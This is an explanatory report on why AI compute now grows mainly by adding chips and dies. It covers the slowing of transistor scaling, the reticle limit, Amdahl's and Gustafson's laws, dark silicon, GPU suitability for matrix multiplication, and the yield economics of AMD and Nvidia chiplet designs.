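# Scaling AI compute by adding more chips

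## Why a single chip no longer speeds up as it used to

AI compute is the arithmetic capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. For decades, computers gained capacity mostly because each new processor was faster than the last. A single chip still improves, but more slowly and at a higher price. Manufacturers now add much of the capacity by using more chips, with several in one processor and thousands of processors in one system. How far this can go depends partly on what slowed the improvement of single chips and how much improvement is left.

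### From transistor to processor

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Manufacturers make transistors by the trillion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies, each carrying a complete circuit. A package is the sealed unit that holds one or more dies with their memory and plugs into a circuit board. People use "chip" for both the die and the package, which is confusing when a package holds several dies.

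A central processing unit (CPU) runs general software and executes a sequence of instructions as quickly as possible. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw three-dimensional images, and AI developers adopted them because neural networks consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel. The term "GPU" refers to the whole package, however many dies it contains.

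Processors work in steps timed by a clock, and a 3 GHz clock ticks three billion times a second. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the more useful measure for AI, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A FLOP/s figure needs to include the number format, because the same GPU can usually do many more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones.

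### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Two trends that people often confuse drove the earlier growth in chip performance. Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a die, while Dennard scaling describes how fast those transistors can switch without overheating it.

Moore's law began as a forecast about cost by Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number of components per circuit that made each component cheapest. Too few components wasted the package, and too many left a lot of circuits defective. He put the optimum at 50 components in 1965 and expected 65,000 by 1975, a doubling every year. He based the forecast on a line drawn through five data points (Computer History Museum, *1965*). Since he returned to the subject in 1975, the version in general use has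 been a doubling every two years. Engineers now mostly apply the law to density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, and drop the condition about cost.

Nine years after Moore's article, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor changes its electrical behaviour. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), they divided a transistor's dimensions and voltages by a factor κ and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The circuit's delay then falls to 1/κ of its original value, and its power and area both fall to 1/κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same. They built devices at κ = 5, and once they rescaled the axes by five, the measured curves of the small transistor nearly matched those of the large one.

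### The arithmetic of a shrink

For modern circuits the calculation starts from the power that a circuit draws when it switches:

P = C·V²·f

C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the circuit must move for each volt, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. (The full expression also includes the share of circuits that switch in a given cycle, which a shrink does not change.) *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) gives the example of a 0.7× shrink, the traditional step between one generation of manufacturing process, or "node", and the next. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7×, and the clock can run 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. Power per transistor therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its previous value, and the transistor's area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The same area can then hold twice as many transistors,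 each running 43 percent faster, without giving off more heat.

The result depends on the voltage. If the voltage stays where it is, the V² term no longer shrinks:

| After a 0.7× shrink | Voltage falls to 0.7× | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
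| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

With the voltage fixed and the clock speed rising as before, power density doubles at each node. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by 43 percent. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that, with this doubling, half a die at the new node would use as much power as the full die at the old one.

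Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier against electrons, and the threshold voltage measures the height of that barrier. Heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross anyway, and this flow is the leakage. According to the National Research Council, it grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. Leakage was negligible when thresholds were near 800 millivolts, but by the 90 nm node it had begun to affect the power of the whole chip, and designers could not lower the threshold much further. They also could not lower the supply voltage alone, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the supply and threshold voltages. Dennard and colleagues had already noted in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behaviour "does not scale as desired", though their concern then was memory circuits.

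APNIC's *Chiplets* (2023) dates the break to the 130 nm node, after which each new node cut the voltage by only 2 to 5 percent. It reports that clock speeds could then rise only 10 to 12 percent per node at constant power density. The formula alone allows no rise, so other improvements, such as insulating materials with lower capacitance, presumably made the increase possible.

Clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* dates the stall to 2004, while Rieger dates it to the late 2000s. According to Rieger, power density peaked at the 65 nm node at about 100 watts per square centimetre, a level above which it is very difficult to remove the heat.

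Fixed voltage was one of several causes. Designers had been raising clock speeds faster than transistors were improving, by doing less work in each clock cycle. The National Research Council found that a cycle lasted 60 to 90 times the delay of a basic logic gate in the late 1980s, but only 12 to 25 times by 2003–2004. This practice increased power even while voltages were falling, so commercial processors never fully achieved the constant power density of the ideal case. Designers had also nearly exhausted it by the time voltage scaling failed. Wires were another obstacle, because a thinner wire has more resistance and signals along it do not speed up when it shrinks. CPU makers turned to putting several processor cores on one die.

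### What has slowed and what has not

Transistors still improve with each node. The table shows recent and planned steps at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI processors. The N2 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*, and the rest come from TSMC and from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). "Mixed density" refers to a hypothetical chip with 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-die memory and 20 percent analog circuits.

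| Step | Logic density | Mixed density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 3× | – | up to +30% | −55% | 2018 |
| N5 to N3E | about 1.6× | – | about +20% | over −30% | late 2023 |
| N3E to N2 | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | +10–15% | −25–30% | late 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | – | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% | 2027 |
| N2 to A14 | 1.23× | 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% | 2028 |

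The speed and power columns are alternatives, so a designer who takes the full speed gain gets no power savings, and vice versa. Under Dennard scaling, a node brought 43 percent more speed with no increase in power density, so gains of 10 to 15 percent are much smaller. Energy gains have shrunk less. Cutting power by a quarter or more at the same speed helps a great deal when heat or electricity is the limit.

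Whether growth in transistor density has slowed is disputed. Rieger found that the density of logic transistors nearly doubled every two years, on average, from the 90 nm node up to 2019. The spacing of the printed patterns shrank to 0.8× every two years, which by itself would have raised density by only 56 percent. Engineers achieved the rest by turning part of the transistor upright to form a fin and by stacking electrical contacts on top of the switching gate instead of beside it. Rieger also points out that density doubled only about every three years before the 1990s, which makes the fast period look like the exception. In 2023, Constantin also judged that the density of the best available hardware was still growing exponentially.

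APNIC disagrees about the nodes after 7 nm. It reports density gains of 1.4 to 1.65 times per node and a wait between full nodes that has grown from 18 months to two and a half years or more. Much of the disagreement arises because Rieger's data stop where APNIC's slowdown starts. TSMC's own figures now support the slowdown. N3E entered volume production in late 2023 and A14 is due in 2028. Multiplying the density gains between them gives about 1.5 times the logic density in four to five years, a pace at which doubling takes roughly eight years.

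The same trend is milder in finished products, partly because they don't use the newest nodes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists transistor counts and die sizes for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Dividing the counts by the sizes gives 25 million transistors per square millimetre for the P100 of 2016 and 98 million for the H100 of 2022, a doubling about every three years. Density rose 2.6 times from the 16 nm P100 to the 7 nm A100, less than the threefold gain TSMC advertises for logic.

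One reason for the gap is that part of a die is memory rather than logic. Static random-access memory (SRAM) is fast memory built from transistors on the processor die, and it keeps data close to the arithmetic units. The H100 has 50 megabytes of it in its second-level cache alone, compared with 4 in the P100's. APNIC notes that SRAM density did not improve between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 31.8 megabits per square millimetre for N3E and 38 for N2, a gain of about 20 percent. Commentators who had concluded that SRAM had stopped scaling were therefore premature, but this is a single improvement after a long flat stretch, and a small one by older standards.

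Whether transistors are still getting cheaper is harder to settle. Constantin uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, in which the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm node in 2011 and has risen since. If that is right, Moore's law in its original form, as a claim about the cheapest transistor, ended well over a decade ago. Rieger, working from an Intel presentation, puts the rise in the cost of a square millimetre of processed silicon at 30 to 35 percent per generation after 22 nm. This need not make transistors more expensive. If density doubles while the area costs 35 percent more, each transistor costs about a third less. If density rises by only 20 percent, each transistor costs around 10 percent more. The cost of a transistor therefore depends largely on how much density improves, and at the gains TSMC now quotes, any rise of more than about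 a fifth in the price of a square millimetre makes each transistor more expensive.

### The reticle limit

When transistors shrink slowly, a manufacturer can still fit more of them on a die by making the die bigger. GPU makers did this until they reached the size limit set by the lithography machine. Lithography prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, onto the wafer. The machine exposes one rectangular field at a time, and an ordinary die has to fit inside a single field. In the industry's standard machines, the field measures 26 by 33 mm (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*), or 858 mm².

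NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100 as its main processor for large-scale AI. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*, the chip has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm², which fills 95 percent of the 858 mm² exposure field. Figures collected by Wccftech show that NVIDIA's dies grew from 551 mm² in the K40 to 610 mm² in the P100 and 815 mm² in the V100. Growth then stopped, with the A100 at 826 mm² and the H100 at 814 mm². Using the remaining 44 mm² of the field would make the H100's die about 5 percent larger.

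The next generation of lithography tightens the limit. High-NA machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use larger optics to print finer features, but those optics magnify more strongly in one direction. With masks of the present size, this shrinks the exposure field to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², which is too small for an H100. TechSpot reports that ASML aims to restore the full field with 12-inch masks, with a target date of 2033. All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* puts the resulting maximum at around 800 mm², about the size of today's large dies. TSMC has avoided the problem for now because none of its nodes through 2029 needs a High-NA machine.

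### Where more performance can come from

The useful performance of an AI system is a product of six factors:

**total performance = packages × dies per package × area per die × transistors per area × operations per transistor per second × utilisation**

For one H100, the first four factors come to 1 × 1 × 814 mm² × 98.3 million transistors per mm², or 80 billion transistors. Operations per transistor per second depends on the clock speed, the share of the die that does arithmetic, and the number format. A GPU can raise this factor without a faster clock by replacing general-purpose circuitry with multipliers or by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real job achieves.

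Dies can hardly get any larger. Transistor density still rises, but only by about a fifth per node at the leading edge, and clock speeds rise slowly. The number of packages and the number of dies in each have no comparable physical limit. Moore acknowledged in 1965 that it might prove "more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions", packaged separately and wired together.

The factors affect one another. Packing more transistors into a chip at a fixed voltage can force a lower clock speed, and adding dies or packages makes data travel further, which can lower utilisation. Doubling the silicon therefore doubles performance only if the work divides cleanly and the links between the pieces are fast enough.

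## Why GPUs gain more than CPUs from extra silicon

A GPU training a neural network can gain almost in proportion to the silicon added, while a CPU running a single program whose steps depend on one another gains little. This difference comes at least as much from the work people run on the chips as from the chips' design.

### Two ways to spend transistors

A CPU core works through one chain of instructions, or thread, and is slowed mainly by waiting. An instruction often needs the result of the one before it, and data can be slow to arrive from main memory. *The Future of Microprocessors*, a 2011 review based mostly on Intel data, reports that the time to fetch a number from main memory has grown from tens to hundreds of clock cycles.

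Much of a modern core therefore consists of circuits that shorten or hide the wait but do no arithmetic. Caches keep copies of recently used data nearby. Branch predictors guess which instructions a program will run after its next decision, so the core can start on them early. Out-of-order execution lets the core run later instructions that are ready while earlier ones wait. According to the review, faster transistors account for almost a hundredfold of a thousandfold rise in performance over 20 years, which leaves a bit more than tenfold for all such improvements in design.

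A GPU holds thousands of threads at once, and when one has to wait for memory, the hardware switches to another. Each thread runs slowly, but the arithmetic units stay busy. The design also needs fewer control circuits, because a single instruction can direct a whole group of arithmetic units, each working on different numbers. NVIDIA explains in its programming guide that a GPU uses more of its transistors for processing data, and fewer for caching and flow control, than a CPU does.

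GPU cores are much smaller than CPU cores. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated from die photographs that eight simple GPU cores, including their shared cache and storage for 1,024 threads in total, fit in the area of one Intel Atom, a low-power CPU.

Engineers make a bigger GPU mostly by adding copies of the same block. In Nvidia's GPUs, this block is the streaming multiprocessor (SM). *MCM-GPU* (Arunkumar, Bolotin et al., 2017) lists 16 SMs and 3 billion transistors for an Nvidia Fermi GPU, and 56 SMs and 15.3 billion transistors for a Pascal GPU three generations later.

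### Pollack's rule

Enlarging a single core brings diminishing returns. Pollack's rule, which the Intel engineer Fred Pollack drew from several generations of processors, puts a number on them:

**speed of one core ∝ √(transistors in the core)**

Doubling a core's logic therefore makes it about 1.4 times as fast. *Thousand Core Chips* (Borkar, 2007) estimated that two smaller cores could instead deliver 70 to 80 percent more performance than one of them, if the software can use both. The table applies the rule to a designer with four times as many transistors as before.

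| How the designer uses 4× the transistors | Speed on one thread | Speed on fully parallel work |
|---|---|---|
| One core, four times as large | 2× | 2× |
| Four cores of the original size | 1× | up to 4× |
| Sixteen cores, each a quarter of the original size | 0.5× | up to 8× |

In the last row, a core with a quarter of the transistors has half the speed, so dividing the same transistors among smaller cores raises total throughput. If a designer splits T transistors evenly among N cores, each core's speed is proportional to √(T/N), and total throughput is proportional to N × √(T/N) = √(N × T). With the same transistors, a hundred times as many cores give ten times the throughput, though each core is a tenth as fast. Borkar proposed such a choice, using a billion logic transistors for either 10 large cores or 1,000 small ones.

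*The Future of Microprocessors* gives a less extreme case. 150 million logic transistors can make either six large cores with a combined throughput of 6 or 30 small cores with a combined throughput of 13, where one large core has a throughput of 1.

The rule only roughly fits past CPUs, and cores can't shrink forever. Each core needs some minimum circuitry, and more cores need a larger network to connect them. Borkar put that network's power at about 150 watts for a chip of very small cores, half of the estimated 300 watts for the whole die.

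### Amdahl's law

Total throughput is a poor guide to how long one program takes if some of its steps have to run in order. Amdahl (1967) used this to argue against building computers out of many processors. The paper contains no equations, but Amdahl's law takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose a program takes one unit of time on one processor, and a share s of that time goes to serial work, which only one processor at a time can do. The remaining 1 − s divides evenly among N processors. The program then takes s + (1 − s)/N, and dividing the old time by the new gives

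**speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)**

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. No number of processors can take it any higher.

| Serial share | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 19.6× | 20× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |
| 0.1% | 9.9× | 91× | 500× | 1,000× |
| 0.01% | 10.0× | 99× | 909× | 10,000× |

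With 5 percent serial work, going from 100 to 1,000 processors raises the speedup only from 16.8 to 19.6. With 0.01 percent, nearly all of the added processors are useful. Small differences in the serial share matter much less on ten processors than on a thousand, where they can determine whether the machine is worth buying.

Amdahl's estimate of the share of work that must run serially was pessimistic. "Data management housekeeping" had accounted for about 40 percent of executed instructions for a decade, and Amdahl thought programmers might halve that figure but could not cut it by two-thirds. This would limit parallel computers to five to seven times the speed of one processor.

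Amdahl's paper also made an economic argument. Data from the 1960s showed that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so spending twice as much on one machine bought four times the performance. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver only 1.8 times the performance. That argument no longer holds for processor cores. Under Pollack's rule, doubling the transistors in one core makes it 1.4 times as fast, a smaller gain than Amdahl estimated for two processors. His argument about serial work doesn't depend on prices and still applies.

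### Gustafson's reply

Twenty-one years later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to exceed the limit. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics simulations ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. Under Amdahl's formula, their serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent would have limited the speedups to about 110 to 200.

Gustafson pointed out that people rarely buy a larger machine to run the same problem. They use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, and they let the job run about as long as before. The parallel work grows with the machine, while serial tasks such as loading the program stay roughly the same size. Let s′ be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. A single processor would need s′ for the serial part and N times (1 − s′) for the rest, so

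**scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N**

With s′ at 5 percent and 1,000 processors, the result is 950×, compared with 19.6× for a 5 percent serial share in Amdahl's formula.

The two formulas are consistent, but Amdahl's defines the 5 percent as a share of the running time on one processor, and Gustafson's defines it as a share of the running time on 1,000. Serial work that takes 5 percent of the time on 1,000 processors would take only about 0.005 percent on one, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 950×. Amdahl's formula gives how much sooner a fixed problem finishes, while Gustafson's gives how much bigger a problem can be solved in the same time, with a hypothetical single-processor run as the baseline.

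Gustafson's law fits AI training because developers have mostly used larger clusters to train larger models on more data, rather than to train an old model in a few minutes. When a person is waiting for one answer from a given model, the amount of work is fixed, so Amdahl's law applies.

### One large core or many small ones

In *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2007) combined Amdahl's law with a fixed budget of chip resources that designers can divide among cores in different ways. They compared chips with identical cores, chips with cores of different sizes, and chips whose cores can work together on serial code. They concluded that designers should keep looking for ways to speed up serial work, even inefficient ones. Under Pollack's rule, tripling a core's serial speed takes nine times the resources, but it can still make the chip faster overall.

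For example, if a chip has room for 256 small cores and runs a program with 1 percent serial work, using 256 identical cores makes it 1 / (0.01 + 0.99/256) = 72 times as fast as one small core. Replacing nine of the small cores, or 3.5 percent of the chip, with one large core that is three times as fast nearly doubles the speedup to 137. The serial part then takes a third of the time, and the parallel part has the equivalent of 250 small cores.

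In *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, Sun and Chen (2010) called this analysis pessimistic because it assumes a fixed workload, the same objection Gustafson raised.

Hill and Marty (2017) noted in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that server chips had gone from two cores to 28 in about a decade, while laptops had gone only from two cores in a 2006 MacBook Pro to four in the 2017 model. They admitted that they had underestimated the effects of the end of Dennard scaling. They thought the design with unequal cores had held up best as a description of chips that pair a few CPU cores with a GPU, such as an AMD chip with four CPU cores and 512 GPU cores. AI servers divide the work in much the same way, with CPUs handling the serial and irregular tasks and GPUs doing most of the arithmetic.

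### Dark silicon

Power limits the number of cores even when the software could use more. Each shrink in transistor size now raises power density, so a chip with a fixed power budget can't run all of its transistors at full speed. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how much of a chip would go dark at future manufacturing nodes. They measured the trade-off between speed, area and power on existing processors, projected it to those nodes, and searched for the best chip for each of 12 parallel programs. Every chip had to fit the area and power of four Intel cores from 2008, which was 111 mm² and 125 watts without the larger caches. Under the industry's roadmap, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at the 22 nm node and more than half at 8 nm. Performance would rise 7.9 times over five generations, compared with 32 times if it doubled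 every generation. With more cautious assumptions about transistors, the gain fell to 3.7 times.

The industry roadmap was much too optimistic, as the researchers suspected. It implied that an Intel core running at about 3 GHz in 2008 would reach almost 12 GHz at 8 nm.

In this study, GPU-like chips gained less from extra silicon than CPU-like ones. They gained 2.7 times under the roadmap's transistor projections, against 7.9 times for the CPU-like chips, and 2.4 times against 3.5 under the cautious projections. The choice of programs explains much of this result. The share of parallel code in the 12 programs ranged from 75 percent to 99.99 percent, and eight of them could not exceed a tenfold speedup even with practically unlimited power.

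*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a later version of the same study by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, illustrates this with core counts. The best CPU-like chip at 8 nm had 442 cores, but 35 cores were enough for 90 percent of its speedup. For a graphics program that traces rays of light, the best chip had 4,864 cores, and only 8 percent of it was dark.

The dark silicon forecast also assumes fixed area and power. A second die adds area through which heat can escape, so a builder who pays for the electricity and cooling can power both dies. Dark silicon is therefore a stronger argument against packing more transistors into one die than against using more dies.

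### Why neural networks suit GPUs

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer of the network multiplies a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by a matrix of inputs. To multiply two n × n matrices, a computer works out n² results. Each one combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or about 2n operations. The whole product therefore takes about 2n³ operations. It involves 3n² numbers, namely the two input matrices and the result, so

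**operations per number = 2n³ / 3n² = 2n/3**

Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes about 67 operations for each number, and multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 6,700. A large AI GPU can do several hundred operations in the time it takes to read one number from its main memory. It therefore has to wait for data when the matrices are small, but large matrices can keep it busy if the software keeps each number in fast memory on the die while the arithmetic units reuse it.

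The n² results of multiplying two n × n matrices don't depend on one another. At n = 10,000 there are 100 million of them, far more than any GPU has arithmetic units, and they all follow the same steps, so a branch predictor would be of little use. A neural network's layers have to run in order, since each needs the output of the one before, but every layer contains enough parallel work to fill a large GPU. Because the results are independent, programmers can also divide one big multiplication among several GPUs.

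Training a language model suits a GPU well. The text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one large multiplication. It processes a user's prompt the same way.

Writing the answer is harder to divide because a model normally generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the tokens before it. With a single user, the matrix of inputs shrinks to one column. Multiplying an n × n weight matrix by that column takes about 2n² operations on about n² numbers, or two operations per number, however large the model is. On a GPU that can do several hundred operations in the time it takes to read one number from memory, about 99 percent of the arithmetic capacity sits idle. Faster memory would speed up generation, but more arithmetic units would not. Spreading the weights over several GPUs that read their shares at the same time also helps,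 until communication between the GPUs takes up the time saved.

Companies that run AI services avoid much of this problem by processing many users' requests together. With b users, the GPU reads each weight once and applies it b times, so it does about 2b operations per weight read. A few hundred simultaneous users can keep the arithmetic units reasonably busy. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the GPU also has to read stored data about each user's conversation, which it can't share between users. Companies can also have a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once, which turns some of the serial work into parallel work. Even so, extra silicon makes it easier to serve more people than to answer one person faster.

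### A test with 48 programs

Arunkumar and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tested how well ordinary GPU programs could use a much bigger chip. They simulated GPUs with 32 to 256 SMs, the largest about 4.5 times the size of any GPU then on sale, and increased cache and memory speed in proportion. The 48 programs covered machine learning, fluid dynamics, medical imaging, graph search and other fields.

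Of the 48 programs tested, 33 had enough parallel work to fill all 256 SMs. These reached 87.8 percent of linear scaling on average, so eight times as many SMs made them about seven times as fast. The other 15 levelled off because they had too few threads to occupy the larger chip.

A program needed only 25 percent of linear scaling to count as highly parallel, which is equivalent to doubling its speed on eight times the hardware. The average shows that most programs in this group did far better. The simulation treated the GPU as a single die, too large to manufacture, so these figures leave out any loss from joining separate dies, which the paper discusses later.

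Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much faster programs could run with more than 256 SMs. If serial work caused the whole shortfall, a sevenfold gain from eight times the hardware would imply that about 2 percent of the run time on the 32-SM chip is serial. The same programs on the same data could then never run more than about 50 times as fast as on that chip. To get further gains, users would need to run bigger problems, as they did at Sandia.

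Hutcheson (2025) writes in *The Nvidia versus AMD AI Chiplet Battle* that GPU work was so easy to split that more transistors were always better and there were "no demand-side limits". That is close to true for training large neural networks, but too strong for GPU programs in general, since almost a third of the programs in this test stopped gaining.

CPUs can also use extra silicon well when they have many separate jobs. Borkar compared chips with 12 large, 48 medium and 144 small CPU cores, all with the same power and total cache. With one program spread across the whole chip, the 144 small cores did poorly. As the number of programs rose to eight, the chips with medium and small cores did relatively better, because one program's serial section no longer held up the others. A server that answers thousands of unrelated web requests has many such separate jobs. AMD can therefore sell server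 CPUs made of several dies, even though the extra dies don't make a single thread run faster.

Independent jobs still compete for shared resources such as cache, memory bandwidth and network connections. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* treats this competition as a hidden form of serial work and suggests that dark silicon becomes a problem once less than about 99 percent of the work is effectively parallel. For databases and web servers, it cites projections in which limits on power and off-chip memory bandwidth leave much of a future chip dark, even when many requests are waiting.

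## Building one processor from several dies

Companies build a processor from several dies for two reasons. Small dies lose less silicon to manufacturing defects, which can make a processor cheaper. Joining several full-size dies gives a processor more silicon than the reticle limit allows on one die, but makes it more expensive. AMD split its first EPYC server processors into several dies to save money. Nvidia has joined two full-size dies in its main AI GPUs since the Blackwell generation of 2024 because one die could not get any larger.

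Engineers call a die that works with other dies in the same package a chiplet.

### Yield and die size

Yield is the share of manufactured dies that work. Every wafer has a few defects, such as stray particles or badly printed patterns, and a single defect can ruin a die. The simplest model assumes that defects occur at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that every defect ruins its die.

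A die of area A then has A·D defects on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide the die into n tiny squares, each with a probability A·D/n of containing a defect. The die works only if all n squares are clean, which has a probability of (1 − A·D/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller and n grows, this approaches

**Y = e^(−A·D)**

At 0.1 defects per cm², an 800 mm² die has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45 percent. A 400 mm² die has a yield of e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. Dividing the area of the dies by their yield gives the silicon that a manufacturer has to process for each working product:

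| Dies making up 800 mm² | Area of each die | Yield of each die | Silicon per working product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 mm² | 45% | 1,780 mm² |
| 2 | 400 mm² | 67% | 1,194 mm² |
| 4 | 200 mm² | 82% | 977 mm² |
| 8 | 100 mm² | 90% | 884 mm² |

Splitting the die in half saves a third of the silicon. Splitting it further saves less and less, because most of the small dies already work.

These figures assume that defects are spread evenly. In practice they tend to cluster, so some dies have several defects and more have none. *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation* (Loh and Swaminathan, 2023) gives a common alternative, Y = 1/(1 + D·A)^N, where the exponent N depends on the manufacturing process. With N = 1, the yields rise to 56 and 71 percent, and cutting the die in half saves 22 percent of the silicon.

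### Testing, repair and assembly

The saving also depends on testing the dies before assembly. If a manufacturer paired 400 mm² dies without testing them, both would work in 0.67 × 0.67 = 45 percent of packages, the same yield as for one large die. Testing lets the manufacturer discard a bad die without losing a good one.

Some faulty dies pass the test. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes them in its cost model as part of the apparent yield. If a test misses 5 percent of the faulty 400 mm² dies, about 2.4 percent of the dies that pass are faulty. This spoils 5 percent of packages with two dies and 22 percent of packages with ten, so large packages need much better tests.

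Manufacturers can also still use many faulty dies. A GPU die consists largely of identical SMs, so Nvidia can switch off a faulty SM and sell the die. Jon Peddie Research lists 224 SMs for Rubin, the two-die GPU that follows Blackwell. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) counts what appear to be 248 in a schematic image of the same GPU. If the image is accurate, each die can have up to 12 faulty SMs and still meet the full specification.

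Repair weakens the cost argument for small dies. Suppose SMs cover 60 percent of an 800 mm² die and only the other 320 mm² has to be free of defects. The yield rises from 45 percent to e^(−0.32), or 73 percent. Two 400 mm² dies with the same proportion of SMs would each yield 85 percent, so splitting the large die would save 15 percent of the silicon, compared with 33 percent without repair. The 60 percent is only an illustration, but repair always helps large dies most because they have the most defects.

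Assembly also causes losses. If each part bonds correctly with probability b, a package with m parts works with probability b^m. If b is 99 percent, a package with two compute dies and eight memory stacks has a 90 percent chance of working, and one with ten dies and 20 stacks has a 74 percent chance. Each failure can also destroy good dies and expensive memory. AMD (2024) acknowledges in a white paper that the yield of a whole system can be lower even when its chiplets have higher yields.

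Actual assembly yields are better than in this example. In TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), a TSMC vice president says that yields for the company's largest packages in volume production exceed 98 percent for several AI products and reach 99 percent for some. For a package with two compute dies and 12 memory stacks, an overall yield of 98 percent means about 99.86 percent per part. At that rate, a package with 30 parts would still yield 96 percent if its larger size caused no new problems.

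The links between dies also take up silicon. AMD's first EPYC processor had four dies of 213 mm², or 852 mm² in total. AMD's engineers estimated that this was about 10 percent more than a single 32-core die would have needed, according to The Next Platform. AMD still put the total cost of the four dies 41 percent below that of the single die, 3D InCites reports.

AMD's estimate compares a real product with a hypothetical one, but the simple yield model roughly supports it. At 0.1 defects per cm², a single die of 775 mm² takes 1,680 mm² of silicon per working processor. The four small dies take 1,054 mm², 37 percent less. At 0.11 defects per cm², the reduction would be 41 percent, matching AMD's estimate.

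Packaging costs offset part of these savings. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors with several dies, found the cost advantage hard to achieve in practice because of packaging and the links between dies. *Monad* (2023) compared systems of three chiplets with single dies of the same total area. Splitting saved money for chips as large as Google's TPU, an AI processor. For Gemmini, a much smaller design, splitting made the dies hardly any cheaper, and bonding them added to the cost.

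Even splitting a processor into dozens of dies can save money if assembly works well. In *Chiplet-Gym* (2024), packaging a 60-chiplet design cost 1.62 times as much as packaging a single-die processor when 99 percent of bonds succeeded, and 1.28 times as much when bonding was nearly perfect. The savings on the dies outweighed the extra packaging cost because the dies accounted for most of the manufacturing cost.

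### AMD's small chiplets and Nvidia's large dies

AMD found another way to save money with its second EPYC generation. Loh and Swaminathan, who both work at AMD, describe a processor with eight chiplets made on a 7 nm process and a larger die made on a cheaper 12 nm process. The chiplets hold the CPU cores, and the larger die holds the memory controllers and external connections, many of which hardly shrink on a newer node. AMD also uses the same chiplet in several products, which spreads the cost of designing it.

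Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, has two dies near the reticle limit and eight HBM stacks, according to TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100.

This design saves nothing on yield. In the simple model without repair, each 800 mm² die takes 1,780 mm² of silicon, so two take about 3,560 mm². Eight dies of 200 mm² would provide the same 1,600 mm² of working silicon from 1,954 mm². Repair narrows the gap. If SMs cover 60 percent of every die, the two large dies take about 2,200 mm² and the eight small ones about 1,730 mm², so Nvidia's choice uses 27 percent more silicon.

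Moving data between dies is slower and takes more energy than moving it within a die, so it helps to split a processor into fewer dies. Hutcheson argues that Nvidia designs for maximum performance and AMD for cost, and that each further split loses some performance per watt. AMD's MI350, an AI GPU with 185 billion transistors, has eight chiplets, while Nvidia's B200 has two.

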